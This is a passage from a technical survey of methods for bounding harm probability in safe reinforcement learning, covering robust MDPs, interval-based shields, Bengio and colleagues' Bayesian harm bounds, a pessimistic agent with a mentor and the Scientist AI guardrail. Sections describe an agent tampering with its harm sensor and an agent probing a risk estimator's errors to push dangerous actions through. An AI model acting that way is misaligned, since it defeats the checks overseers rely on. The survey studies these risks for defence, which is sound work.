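They then tested the methods on two complete MDPs. RiverSwim, a small standard test problem, had an uninformative prior. The other MDP modelled the management of an invasive species, with the population divided into 20 levels and a prior based on population growth. RSVF gave the tightest bounds in both, but none of the three methods failed even once, so even RSVF was too cautious. *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel and Petrik, 2018), an earlier version of the work, reported that RSVF bounds were almost twice as tight as those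 from credible regions in the species problem.

Petrik and Russell, like Mannor and colleagues, treated any transition absent from the data as impossible. This made the Hoeffding region smaller, which gave it some advantage in these tests.

Russel and Petrik attribute the remaining caution to approximating the shape of the sets, dividing the error probability among all rows, and letting an adversary choose each row independently. The last two affect almost every method of this kind.

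### Dividing the error probability

To keep the total error probability below δ, these methods usually divide δ equally among the state-action pairs, so each gets δ/(S × A). The bridge has 2,000 pairs, so if δ is 10%, each gets 0.005%. If the belief about a slip's probability is Beta(1, 15), this raises the bound from 14%, the 90% quantile, to 48%.

The effect compounds over several steps. With all counts at 1, an agent on the inner square falls within two steps only if it slips twice, and the belief about the probability of each slip is Beta(1, 4). The table compares ways of bounding the risk with 90% confidence.

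| Method | Bound on the two-step risk |
|---|---|
| Quantile of the two-step risk itself | 10% |
| Cantelli bound with the exact variance | 20% |
| Worst case, error divided between the two rows involved | 28% |
| Worst case, error divided among all 2,000 rows | 84% |

The last bound is almost useless for this decision, but the same set of rows also gives bounds for every other decision on the bridge. An agent that only wants to judge its next move can divide the error among the few rows that the move involves. This is valid for a credible bound because the data and the planned later actions are fixed before the agent calculates the probability. For a confidence bound, the later actions depend on the random data, so the agent has to include all the rows it might have chosen.

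Knowing that some rows are alike also helps. If the robot knew that each action had the same slip probabilities on every square, it would have five rows to learn instead of 2,000, and each row would get an error probability of 2%. Observations of an action from every square would also count towards the same estimate.

*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) uses a related structure, in which a state consists of several components that change independently given the current state and action. The paper's example is a network of computers, where each machine's chance of failing depends only on its own state and its neighbours' states. Learning a separate set of plausible transition probabilities for each component, instead of one for every state of the whole network, reduced the data needed by orders of magnitude in the paper's tests.

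The adversary's problem then becomes harder to solve because it involves products of probabilities from different components. Suppose one component fails with a probability between 20% and 60%, and another with a probability between 10% and 30%. Multiplying the limits gives a range for each of the four joint outcomes. But these ranges also allow combinations that no pair of failure probabilities could produce, such as 18%, 14%, 24% and 44%. Including them keeps the bound valid but makes it looser. Schnitzer and colleagues add linear constraints that exclude many of these combinations.

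### An adversary that chooses each row separately

The recursion takes the maximum separately for each state and action. This matches the ambiguity set only if every combination of plausible rows is itself plausible, a property called rectangularity.

Real uncertainties are often linked. Suppose a robot has to cross two squares of a bridge, and on each there is a 10% chance of a gust of wind. On the first square, a gust from the left blows it off the bridge, and on the second, a gust from the right does. The robot doesn't know what share of gusts come from the left, but it knows the share is the same on both squares. Whatever the share is, the total risk of being blown off is at most 10%. A rectangular adversary can make every gust come from the left on the first square and from the right on the second, which gives a risk of 19%.

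Grand-Clément shows that without rectangularity, finding the worst case can be NP-hard even for a single fixed policy. The proof reduces the problem of finding a route that visits every point of a network exactly once to the adversary's problem of keeping the agent away from a rewarding state for as long as possible. With rectangular sets, the backward recursion works because the adversary faces an ordinary MDP, in which its "action" in each state is a choice of rows.

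Rectangularity also gives the adversary more power than the agent's belief justifies, because both slips on the inner square can be unusually likely at once, as with Han and colleagues' tail average at every step. Taking the 90% quantile of each slip's probability gives a risk of 19% instead of 10%, even without dividing the error probability.

### The percentile criterion

The robust calculation often replaces a problem that is harder to solve directly. The percentile criterion, which Delage and Mannor studied in 2010, selects the policy with the best guaranteed result at a given confidence. For rewards, this means choosing a policy and a number y to maximize y, subject to the return being at least y with probability 1 − δ under the belief. For risk, it would mean minimizing y, subject to the risk being at most y with probability C.

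For a fixed policy, the best y is the quantile that an agent can estimate by sampling environments. The percentile criterion also requires searching over policies. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) uses rectangular sets for this search because the general robust problem is NP-hard. If the set contains the true model with probability 1 − δ, the robust solution satisfies the condition, but its y may be far from the best available.

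A smaller credible region usually helps, but *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that credible regions can remain suboptimal even when their shape is optimised for the values of the next states. This agrees with the reasoning behind RSVF, since a credible region must contain the true row, which the percentile criterion does not require.

### Intervals and how they learn

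Most action filters of this kind use an interval MDP, in which each transition has a lower and an upper limit on its probability. This makes the worst-case row of transition probabilities easy to find. The adversary gives every next state its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability from the most dangerous state to the least, filling each to its upper limit until the total is one.

One way to get the intervals is to apply Hoeffding's inequality to each transition and divide the allowed error probability among all of them. The resulting interval MDP contains the true MDP with a stated probability, but the intervals narrow slowly, in proportion to 1/√N after N visits.

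Suilen, Simão and colleagues proposed a faster alternative, linearly updating intervals, in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022). Each interval starts with a prior strength n, which works like a number of imaginary observations. If the agent takes the action N times and sees the transition k times, the limits become

new lower limit = (n × old lower limit + k) / (n + N),

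new upper limit = (n × old upper limit + k) / (n + N).

Each limit is the posterior mean under a different prior. The interval therefore shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of prior, but not how far the observed frequency might differ from the true probability by chance. When the observed frequency falls outside the current interval, the method uses a weaker prior for the limit on that side, which makes the new interval wider.

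The interval's width shrinks in proportion to 1/(n + N), while the sampling error of a frequency shrinks only like 1/√N, so the interval eventually becomes narrower than the sampling error. For example, with a prior interval from almost 0 to 1, a strength of n = 10 and a true transition probability of 20%, the interval after N = 1,000 visits is one percentage point wide and contains the true value only about a third of the time. Its upper limit, which matters most for risk, is too low about a quarter of the time. For rare hazards, the upper limit is more reliable at first. If the true probability is 1%, it is almost never too low after 1,000 visits, but it is too low about 17% of the time after 10,000.

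*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) acknowledges that these intervals are not guaranteed to include the true MDP, but reports that in experiments they were tighter and still sound. The method converges to the true probabilities in the long run if the environment doesn't change, and remains usable if it does, because the agent can keep updating the intervals.

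### Learning the filter while exploring

In the tests described earlier, Brorholt and colleagues compared both kinds of interval with single estimates. They also compared pessimistic and optimistic readings of the intervals. If an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a pessimistic filter uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic filter uses the lower figure and allows it.

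The optimistic reading is meant to encourage exploration and gives no upper bound on risk. It blocks an action only if the action would be too dangerous even under the most favourable plausible probabilities. Before the first update, the optimistic filters classified almost every action as safe.

Their default filter used linearly updating intervals with the pessimistic reading, so it took the worst case over a set that might not contain the true transition probabilities. The table shows the final policy's average reward and its share of unsafe episodes for different intervals between recalculations of the filter. In the sinkholes task, the agent has to reach one of several goals without falling into a hole.

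| Task | States | Update every 250 episodes | Every 1,000 (default) | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | 14.94, 12.9% unsafe | 14.89, 8.3% unsafe | 14.72, 7.0% unsafe |
| Ant and predator | 400 | −10.74, 9.7% unsafe | 5.27, 4.5% unsafe | 6.06, 4.0% unsafe |
| Sinkholes | 400 | 78.71, 5.4% unsafe | 57.05, 3.6% unsafe | 57.93, 3.6% unsafe |
| Two roads | 202 | 5.12, 0% unsafe | 5.12, 0% unsafe | 5.12, 0% unsafe |
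| Gravity well | 2,000 | −2.32, 0% unsafe | 8.27, 3.9% unsafe | 12.92, 8.2% unsafe |

More frequent updates did not reliably improve the policy. In the first two tasks they made it less safe, possibly because an early filter, based on little data, limited what the agent later learned. In most tasks, the default filter led to about as many violations during training as a filter given the true probabilities from the start.

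The Hoeffding intervals needed more data and were sometimes still too wide to be useful at the end of training. Near the gravity well, the final policy with these intervals and the pessimistic reading was never unsafe, but its average reward was −2.56.

Some of the final policies were unsafe more than 5% of the time, which was the filter's threshold. This does not by itself show that the risk estimates were wrong. The 5% filter evaluates each action from the current state onward and does not count the risk already taken, unlike a filter that limits violations over the whole run. The 5% filter also has to allow an action when none meets the threshold.

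### Learning the filter from a fixed dataset

In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build a filter without any exploration. They use records of an existing policy, called the baseline, to look for a better one before anyone deploys it. Two of them also worked on the adaptive filter, which adopts the same worst-case calculation.

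The method constructs Hoeffding intervals for the transition probabilities from the data. For each action, it calculates the worst-case probability that the agent enters an unsafe state before reaching a target or never reaches one. It blocks every action for which this probability is too high. If the baseline policy sometimes takes a blocked action, the method divides that action's probability equally among the allowed ones. The new policy copies this corrected baseline wherever an action is blocked or has too few observations, and maximises the estimated reward elsewhere.

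With probability at least 1 − δ, every action that passes the threshold has a true risk within the limit if the agent then continues as safely as possible. This guarantee holds only if every state has at least one such action. In states without one, the method falls back on the actions closest to the threshold.

The proof also has a small gap. Hoeffding's inequality applies to intervals centred on the observed frequency, but Galesloot and colleagues centre theirs on the most probable value under a Dirichlet belief. With a prior weight of 5 on each of three next states, a state reached in 90% of 100 visits gets an interval centred on 84%. In a grid with 64 states, the interval would extend about 22 percentage points on either side, so the 6-point shift probably makes little practical difference.

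They tested the method on four problems, with δ at 10% and 1,000 repetitions for each size of dataset:

| Problem | States | Risk limit | Result with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly generated MDPs | 50 | 20% | Better than without it on small datasets, but average return slightly below zero |
| Wet Chicken, a boat near a waterfall | 26 | 20% | Better on small datasets, similar on large ones |
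| Frozen Lake, a slippery grid with holes | 64 | 20% | Almost never a negative return |
| Pacman with two ghosts | about 118,000 | 1% | Average of the worst 1% of runs above the unfiltered average |

The improvement was largest on small datasets and in the worst runs. On small Frozen Lake datasets, the filtered policies often avoided the holes without reaching the goal, whereas the unfiltered policies failed to reach the goal and also took unsafe actions. The filter similarly helped a second learning method, which penalises actions whose estimated value has high variance.

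Galesloot and colleagues judge safety from the returns and do not report how often the policies entered unsafe states. A negative return means that a policy sometimes enters them, but a policy with a positive return may do so too. The results therefore show that the filter produced better policies, but provide only indirect evidence about the risk bound.

In Pacman, the fallback may account for much of the benefit. Two ghosts that can each move in up to four directions give up to 16 next states for each action, or roughly 7.5 million transitions in all. If the allowed error probability is divided among these transitions, estimating each probability to within one percentage point would take about 94,000 observations of the same state and action. Few actions could then pass a 1% limit on worst-case risk, so in most states the filter probably fell back on the actions with the lowest worst-case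 risk. That can still be a good rule, but the guarantee does not cover it.

More data sometimes made the corrected baseline perform worse. As the intervals narrowed, the worst-case risks fell and more of the baseline's actions passed the fixed threshold, including some that lowered its return. On small datasets, the wide intervals had acted like a stricter threshold, much as the overly cautious prior did for the bridge robot.

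Both filters need to know the unsafe states and the transition graph, which lists the next states that can follow each action. The adaptive filter also needs an environment where the agent can restart repeatedly and collect data. The offline filter needs the dataset and a list of target states, and Galesloot and colleagues assume that the rewards are known too. The graph matters most for the bound. If it omitted the slip from an edge square into the drop, both filters would give that slip zero probability, and the adversary could not choose it.

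## Bounds from the most cautious plausible theory

Almost every method so far has needed a list of states and a way to tell which are unsafe. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) requires neither. It spreads the agent's belief over theories and bounds the probability of harm under the true theory without knowing which theory is true.

A theory gives a probability for each possible next observation, given everything the agent has observed so far, so the environment doesn't have to be an MDP. Harm is a yes-or-no event H, and each theory gives a probability of H for a proposed action in the current situation. The developer needs some process that produces data about harm, but doesn't have to write down a safety rule. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of that process to future work.

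Suppose several theories fit the data equally well and one of them is correct, but nobody knows which. A vote among the theories could give the wrong answer if the correct one is in the minority. The highest harm probability under any of the theories is always at least as high as the probability under the correct one. In practice, some theories are much more plausible than others, so the difficulty is deciding which are plausible enough to include.

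The proofs assume that there are finitely or countably many theories and that the true one has a prior weight above zero. A Dirichlet belief doesn't meet these assumptions because it spreads its weight over a continuum, which gives every exact list of probabilities a weight of zero. A designer could replace it with a grid of slip rates, but the proofs would then apply only if the true rate were on the grid.

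### Independent observations

Suppose first that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. An agent could get such data by following the same policy many times and sampling transitions at random from the records. If no two theories give the same distribution, a theorem by Doob implies that the posterior weight of the true theory tends to 1. The true theory therefore outweighs every other theory from some number of observations N onward.

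The harm bound follows in two lines. For a proposed action, let the cautious theory be the one with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability. By definition,

weight of cautious theory × its harm probability ≥ weight of true theory × true harm probability.

After N observations, the true theory has at least as much weight as the cautious theory, so the probability of harm must be at least as high under the cautious theory as under the true theory.

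The weakness is that nobody knows N, and the agent can't tell from its data whether it has passed it. Suppose a robot slips on 2% of its steps, each slip counts as harm, and a rival theory that puts the rate at 1% starts with 1,000 times the weight of the true theory. On average, it takes about 1,600 steps for the true theory to become the cautious one. After 3,200 steps, there is still a 14% chance that the cautious theory is the rival, which estimates the risk at half its true value.

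### When the data depend on the agent

A learning agent's observations are not independent, because it chooses its actions based on earlier results. It may also never collect the data needed to tell two theories apart. The posterior may therefore not converge on the true theory, but Bengio and colleagues show that the true theory is unlikely to lose most of its weight.

Let w be the true theory's current posterior weight. For a possible observation z, let p(z) be its probability under the true theory and p̄(z) its average probability over all theories, weighted by the posterior. Bayes' rule changes the weight to w × p(z) / p̄(z), so its inverse becomes p̄(z) / (w × p(z)). Since z occurs with probability p(z), the average of the new inverse is

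the sum over z of p(z) × p̄(z) / (w × p(z)) = (1/w) × the sum over z of p̄(z) ≤ 1/w.

The sum includes only observations possible under the true theory, so it can be less than 1. A supermartingale is a quantity that never rises on average, whatever has happened so far.

In the bridge example, the robot either never slips or slips on 20% of its steps, and the two theories have equal prior weights. If the 20% theory is true, its inverse weight starts at 2. A clean step, which has probability 80%, raises this to 2.25, and a slip lowers it to 1 because it rules out the other theory. The average after one step is 0.8 × 2.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.

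Ville's inequality limits how far such a quantity can climb. If it is never negative, the probability that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price that doesn't rise on average: if the price could increase twentyfold with a probability above 5%, buying the share and waiting would make a profit. With k = 1/δ, the result is that

with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight.

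On the bridge with δ at 5%, the weight would have to fall from 50% to 2.5%. That takes 17 clean steps in a row, which have a probability of about 2.3%.

The inequality can't be improved much in general. Suppose the true theory has a prior weight of 1% and gives the first observation a probability of only 5%, while the only other theory gives it 100%. If the two theories make the same predictions afterwards, then with probability 5% the true theory's weight falls to about 0.05% after the first observation and stays there.

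### From surviving weight to a bound on harm

The simplest use of this result is what Bengio and colleagues call the weak harm probability bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all proposed actions,

true harm probability ≤ the largest value of (posterior weight × harm probability) / (δ × prior weight of the true theory).

The true theory is one of the candidates for the largest value, and its own posterior weight is at least the denominator.

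A stronger bound comes from first discarding implausible theories, using a cut-off η in a construction adapted from a 2022 theorem by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. The construction ranks theories from highest to lowest posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least η times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest harm probability among the theories kept. Since the combined weight is never more than 1, any theory whose weight exceeds η is kept. If η is below δ times the true theory's prior weight, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, because the true theory's posterior weight then stays above η with at least that probability.

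The calculation starts from a posterior, but the result is a confidence bound because 1 − δ is a probability over repeated draws of the data. The bound holds for all time steps and actions at once, so the filter can compare many actions without dividing the error probability among them. Each theory describes the whole environment, so the worst case can't combine a gust from the left under one theory with a gust from the right under another, as the adversary in a rectangular ambiguity set can.

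### Three theories about a plank

Suppose a robot is about to step on a plank and has three theories about it.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plank is sound | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| The plank is cracked | 0.0999 | 0.2 | 0.01998 |
| The plank is rotten | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.00009 |

The average harm probability is the sum of the products, about 2.1%. If the true theory has a prior weight of 1% and δ is 5%, then η must be just under 0.0005. The cracked plank passes the test easily, but the rotten plank fails because its weight is only 0.0001. The bound is therefore 20%, almost ten times the average.

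The weak bound is 0.01998 / 0.0005, or about 40, which is useless here because no probability exceeds 1. For the weak bound to fall below 10%, every product in the table would have to be under 0.00005. The bound for independent data also selects the cracked plank and gives 20%, but it would hold only if the robot had already made N observations, and N is unknown.

The 20% depends on the prior weight of the true theory. The designer may know the prior weight of every theory on the list, but doesn't know which theory is true.

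| Prior weight of the true theory | δ | η must be below | Theories kept | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.005 | Sound, cracked | 20% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.0005 | Sound, cracked | 20% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.0001 | All three | 90% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.00005 | All three | 90% |

With η just below each limit, a filter with a 25% threshold would allow the step in the first two cases and block it in the others, even though the evidence is the same. Choosing η means deciding which theories the guarantee should cover if they are true. With η at 0.0005 and δ at 5%, it covers theories with a prior weight above 1%, and there can be at most 99 of these because the weights sum to 1. If the list of theories is infinite, infinitely many always fall outside the guarantee.

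The result about the surviving weight also supports a test that doesn't use the unknown number. The agent could keep every theory whose posterior weight is at least δ times its prior weight, and the true theory would pass with probability at least 1 − δ. If the rotten-plank theory started at 1%, it has lost 99% of its weight and drops out at a δ of 5%. If it started at 0.1%, it has lost only 90% and stays in. But this test also keeps every far-fetched theory that the data haven't contradicted. A rich list will usually include one that fits all past observations and predicts disaster from the next action, so the bound will often be close to 100%.

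### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these bounds on a game with ten actions, or arms. Each arm has a known list of ten features, each 0 or 1, and the game has a hidden vector of the same form. An arm's mean reward is the number of positions where its feature list and the hidden vector both have a 1. The actual reward varies around that mean with a standard deviation of 1. The theories are the 1,024 possible hidden vectors, which all start with equal weight.

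If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is about 4.1, which is the average of the best arm's mean reward over random games. The most rewarding arms are therefore the most dangerous, and pulling an arm whose mean equals the limit causes an explosion half the time. An episode has at most 25 steps. The agent uses softmax selection to choose among the arms that the filter allows. If the filter rejects them all, the episode ends.

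They ran 10,000 episodes with each of four filters:

| Filter | Harm probability compared with the threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True theory, for comparison | Under the actual hidden vector | Almost no explosions at low thresholds, many at 10% |
| Posterior average | Averaged over all vectors | No explosions at low thresholds, many at higher ones, and generally less reward than with the true theory |
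| Plausible set | Highest among the plausible vectors | Depends strongly on η |
| Bound for independent data | Under the vector with the largest product of weight and harm probability | About as cautious as the plausible set with a small η |

Even the filter that uses the true theory performs badly with a 10% risk limit, because the limit applies to each step. Twenty-five steps with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of an explosion.

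With η close to 0, the plausible-set filter rejected almost every arm, which led to few explosions and little reward. Much of this comes from the start of the game, when every vector has a weight of 1/1,024. Because 95% confidence requires η to be below about 0.00005, the plausible set initially contains all 1,024 vectors. For an arm with four features, the average harm probability is about 7%, but under the worst vector it is about 45%. At a threshold of 10%, the filter allows only arms with two features or fewer. About 57% of games have no such arm, so the episode ends before the agent has learned anything.

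With η close to 1, the filter considers little more than the most probable vector, so it rarely rejected an arm and explosions were frequent. Raising η increased the agent's reward up to a point, beyond which early explosions lost it more reward than the extra freedom gained. At intermediate values of η, the filter performed much like the posterior average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse. In this test, the worst-case calculation therefore had no clear advantage over the average at the settings where the agent could still play.

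Another test measured how often the bound was at least as high as the true harm probability when an agent chose arms at random, with no filter and no explosions. The theorem guarantees a rate of at least 1 − 1,024 × η, which is no guarantee once η exceeds about 0.1%. For larger η, the bound still held far more often than guaranteed, but the good overall rate came from less dangerous arms. For arms with a true harm probability of 50%, the bound was usually too low when η was large. A filter using such a bound could therefore have an excellent average record and still fail on the dangerous actions it is meant to stop.

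### Tampering with the record of harm

An agent learns about harm from some record of it, such as a fall sensor, a log file or a human report. H could mean that harm has occurred under one theory and that the record shows harm under another. As long as the recording works, both theories give the same probability to every observation, so the ratio of their weights stays the same and more data won't favour the theory about actual harm.

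If the recording fails, the data favour the wrong theory. Suppose the robot falls with its sensor covered, and the log shows no fall. The theory about actual falls gave this entry a probability of 0.1%, while the theory about recorded falls gave it nearly 100%. The observation makes the theory about actual falls about 1,000 times less plausible relative to the other theory, which may push it below the cut-off.

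The plausible set offers some protection before that happens. With a small enough η, it very probably contains both theories as long as the recording has worked. If the theory about actual harm also counts tampering as harmful, the bound for covering the sensor will be high, and the filter will block that action. The posterior average is less reliable here, because the theory about actual harm may have too little weight to raise the average above the threshold.

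Bengio and colleagues claim only that an AI system could avoid a first instance of tampering. After one failure, even an accidental one, the theory that would have classified the next instance as harm may no longer be plausible. The argument also requires a plausible theory that classifies the particular method of tampering with the record as harm.

### Computing the bound

A computer can update every weight exactly for 1,024 theories, but not for a realistic list. Finding the plausible set is harder than approximating the posterior average because the theories that matter may have very little weight. An agent that samples theories from the posterior needs about 6,000 draws for a 95% chance of drawing a particular theory with a weight of 0.0005. In the plank example, a thousand draws would almost certainly include the cracked-plank theory but would have only about a one in ten chance of including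 the rotten-plank theory.

Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to quickly produce approximate posterior samples and to search for cautious theories. A complete theory of the world may be too large to handle, so they also want bounds that need only a partial explanation, much as a person imagines a few ways a plan could go wrong. If people describe harm in ordinary language, the Bayesian belief would also have to cover different interpretations of that description.

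All of these are open problems, and each approximation adds errors that the theorem doesn't cover. The most troubling case is an agent that learns where the risk estimator is wrong. If the estimator mistakenly passes each dangerous action with an independent probability of 1 in 1,000, an agent that proposes 5,000 dangerous actions has a more than 99% chance of getting at least one through. The exact bound avoids this problem because, when it holds, it holds for every action at once.

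Overcaution is a problem even for an agent with unlimited computing power, because a simple theory may fit any amount of data and still predict that a harmless action is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues propose having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour.

### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter had already analysed such an agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). The agent tries to maximise reward and has no separate definition of harm. At each step it collects world-models in order of posterior weight, highest first, until their total weight exceeds β. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest. With the weights from the plank example and β at 95%, the set would again contain the models in which the plank is sound and cracked.

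The mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe, can choose an action whenever the agent asks. To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. It asks the mentor when that reward exceeds its own worst-case estimate by more than a random positive margin. It also asks when its worst-case estimate is zero, which means that every policy available to it could be disastrous.

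Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually earns at least about as much reward as the mentor's and that the probability of asking the mentor tends to zero. The agent can't gather evidence from an action it is blocked from taking, so the mentor supplies it. When the mentor shows that an action is safe, models in which it is disastrous lose weight, and the agent becomes free to take it alone.

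Their safety result concerns events that have never happened. Take any such event E, and consider a world-model identical to the true one except that all rewards are zero once E has occurred. Until E happens, the two models fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed, just as it does for actual and recorded harm. By the supermartingale argument, the true model probably keeps a fair share of its prior weight, and so does its pessimistic twin. If β is high enough, the twin remains in the set, and any policy about to cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that it ever causes E for the first time on its own is at most

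(1 − β) / (prior weight of the pessimistic twin).

If the twin has a prior weight of 0.1%, β must be at least 99.995% to keep this probability below 5%. Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period under the mentor's control could help by raising the weight of the true model before the agent starts to act.

Nobody has to describe E in advance or even recognise it when it happens. The list of world-models only has to include the twin, which Cohen and Hutter ensure by including every model within some limit on computing time and memory. But an agent this pessimistic would also avoid causing harmless or useful events that have never happened before, unless the mentor had caused them first. Once the mentor has caused an event, the theorem no longer protects against it.

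The agent can still improve on its mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. In one example, heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however high β is.

Both performance results apply in the limit of infinite time. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite performance bounds for environments this general, and they point out that the total reward lost through learning can't be bounded because the environment may contain traps. Their agent also requires far too much computation except with very simple sets of models. The approach reduces overcaution in principle, but there is no estimate of how long the agent would depend on its mentor.

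### A guardrail built on an honest predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of approximation. It describes Scientist AI, a design in which a neural network, the Predictor, learns to estimate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. The Predictor's training data separate facts from claims, so a company's claim that its product is safe counts only as evidence that the company made the claim. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its predictions. Separate code makes plans and proposes actions, and the Predictor estimates how likely those actions are to cause harm.

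Bengio and colleagues' guardrail compares the probability of a harmful event if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds it. The guardrail converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and blocks the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.69, it blocks any answer that at least doubles the odds of harm. Unlike under a fixed Φmax, the permitted risk depends on the background risk, which is the probability of harm if the answer is withheld. Doubling the odds raises a background risk of 0.01% to 0.02%, and one of 20% to 33%. The comparison assumes that withholding is the cautious choice, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that situations where doing nothing is risky need a separate analysis.

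The Predictor is trained to estimate the posterior average, whereas the 2024 bound takes the highest harm probability in the plausible set. With the weights from the plank example, a perfectly trained Predictor would output 2.1%, even though a theory with a weight of almost 10% puts the harm probability at 20%. The threshold can include a margin for the Predictor's errors, but a margin chosen for that purpose doesn't guarantee that the estimate exceeds the true risk.

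The main theorem isn't a bound on the risk of an action. It bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose use behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount over the whole deployment. The proof groups Predictors by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and let K be the most by which training can multiply that share within a group. Then

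probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ K × R.

If in every group at most one Predictor in a million is dangerous, and training multiplies that share by at most 100, the probability is at most 1 in 10,000. The algebra is simple, but showing that K and R are small is hard, and neither can be calculated directly in practice.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their illustration, a chatbot can cause severe harm only if the guardrail wrongly passes 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If each mistake had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, though this figure depends on it. A single misunderstanding of what harms a vulnerable person could produce all 10,000 mistakes, with a probability much closer to 1%. They reply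 that errors aligned in this way should still be rare among Predictors with the same loss, but they haven't shown this for any specific scenario.

The paper argues that K should be small because nothing in the training rewards harmful consequences. This is a reasonable basis for doubting that the Predictor will learn to steer events for its own ends. It gives less assurance about ordinary errors that happen to point in the same direction, and the paper explicitly excludes honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power.

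The theorem also defines danger by the posterior instead of by the true world. If nothing in the data indicates that a plank is rotten, a Predictor that matches the posterior perfectly counts as safe when it approves stepping on it. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't settle whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards. The 2024 bound assumes a minimum prior weight for the true theory, but it applies to the true world, so the 2026 theorem can't replace it even if every assumption about training holds.

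LawZero, the non-profit organisation that Bengio founded to develop the design, calls Scientist AI "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems". According to The Logic, its immediate goal is a tool that can be attached to existing models. In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) more cautiously present the design as a set of requirements, with the Predictor to be used alongside access controls, independent checks and human approval. They report no test of how well it estimates harm. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still being built.

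## Continuous environments: Gaussian processes and neural network models

Counting transitions works only if the agent keeps returning to the same states. A real robot never stands in exactly the same place twice, so every count would stay close to its prior value. Dividing the state space into cells helps only in very small problems. A cart balancing a pole has four state variables, and splitting the range of each into 100 intervals gives 100 million cells. For a walking robot with 17 state variables, the same split gives 10³⁴ cells.

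An agent in a continuous environment has to assume that the environment varies smoothly across states, so that each observation is also evidence about nearby states. The two usual models are Gaussian processes and neural networks.

### A belief over functions

Suppose a wheeled robot drives along a bridge and drifts sideways by an amount that depends on its position. The unknown is now a function f, which gives the drift at every position x. A Gaussian process is a belief over such functions in which the values of f at any finite set of positions have a joint normal distribution. The designer specifies a prior mean, usually zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which is the covariance between f(x) and f(x′). Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2019), in *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, use the common squared exponential kernel. In one dimension it is

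k(x, x′) = s² × exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)).

Here s is the standard deviation of f before any data, and the length scale ℓ determines how far the evidence from one observation reaches. After n noisy measurements y, the belief about f(x) is normal with

mean μ(x) = k*ᵀ (K + σ₀²I)⁻¹ y,

variance σ(x)² = k(x, x) − k*ᵀ (K + σ₀²I)⁻¹ k*,

where σ₀ is the standard deviation of the noise, K holds the kernel values between the measured positions, and k* lists those between x and each measured position.

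Let s be 10 cm, ℓ 1 m and σ₀ 1 cm. After a single measurement, the standard deviation is 1.0 cm at the measured position, 4.8 cm half a metre away, 8.0 cm one metre away and 9.9 cm two metres away. The robot has therefore learned almost nothing about the far end of the bridge.

The formula for the variance does not contain y, so the robot's error band is as narrow after it measures a drift of 30 cm, three times the prior standard deviation, as after a drift of 1 cm. Only a change in s, ℓ or σ₀ could widen the band. Polymenakos and colleagues choose the values of these parameters that make the data most probable and then treat those values as known.

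### What the error band assumes

At any single position, the belief gives a 95% probability that f lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. Safety proofs usually need a stronger statement, which covers all positions at once. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, require that with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β × σ(x) for every x and after every episode.

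They treat f as fixed, so this is a confidence bound. It rests on several assumptions: the noise is independent and normal, the designer knows how fast f can change, and f has bounded complexity under the chosen kernel. The measure of complexity is a norm on functions built by adding up kernel-shaped bumps, and the designer has to know an upper limit B on it. The limit restricts how much f can differ between two positions:

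|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ B × √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)).

With the kernel above and B = 2, the drift can change by at most 2 cm over 10 cm. If the drift jumps from 1 cm to 6 cm at the edge of an ice patch, no finite B is large enough. The proof therefore doesn't cover hazards with sharp edges, which are often the most important ones for a robot.

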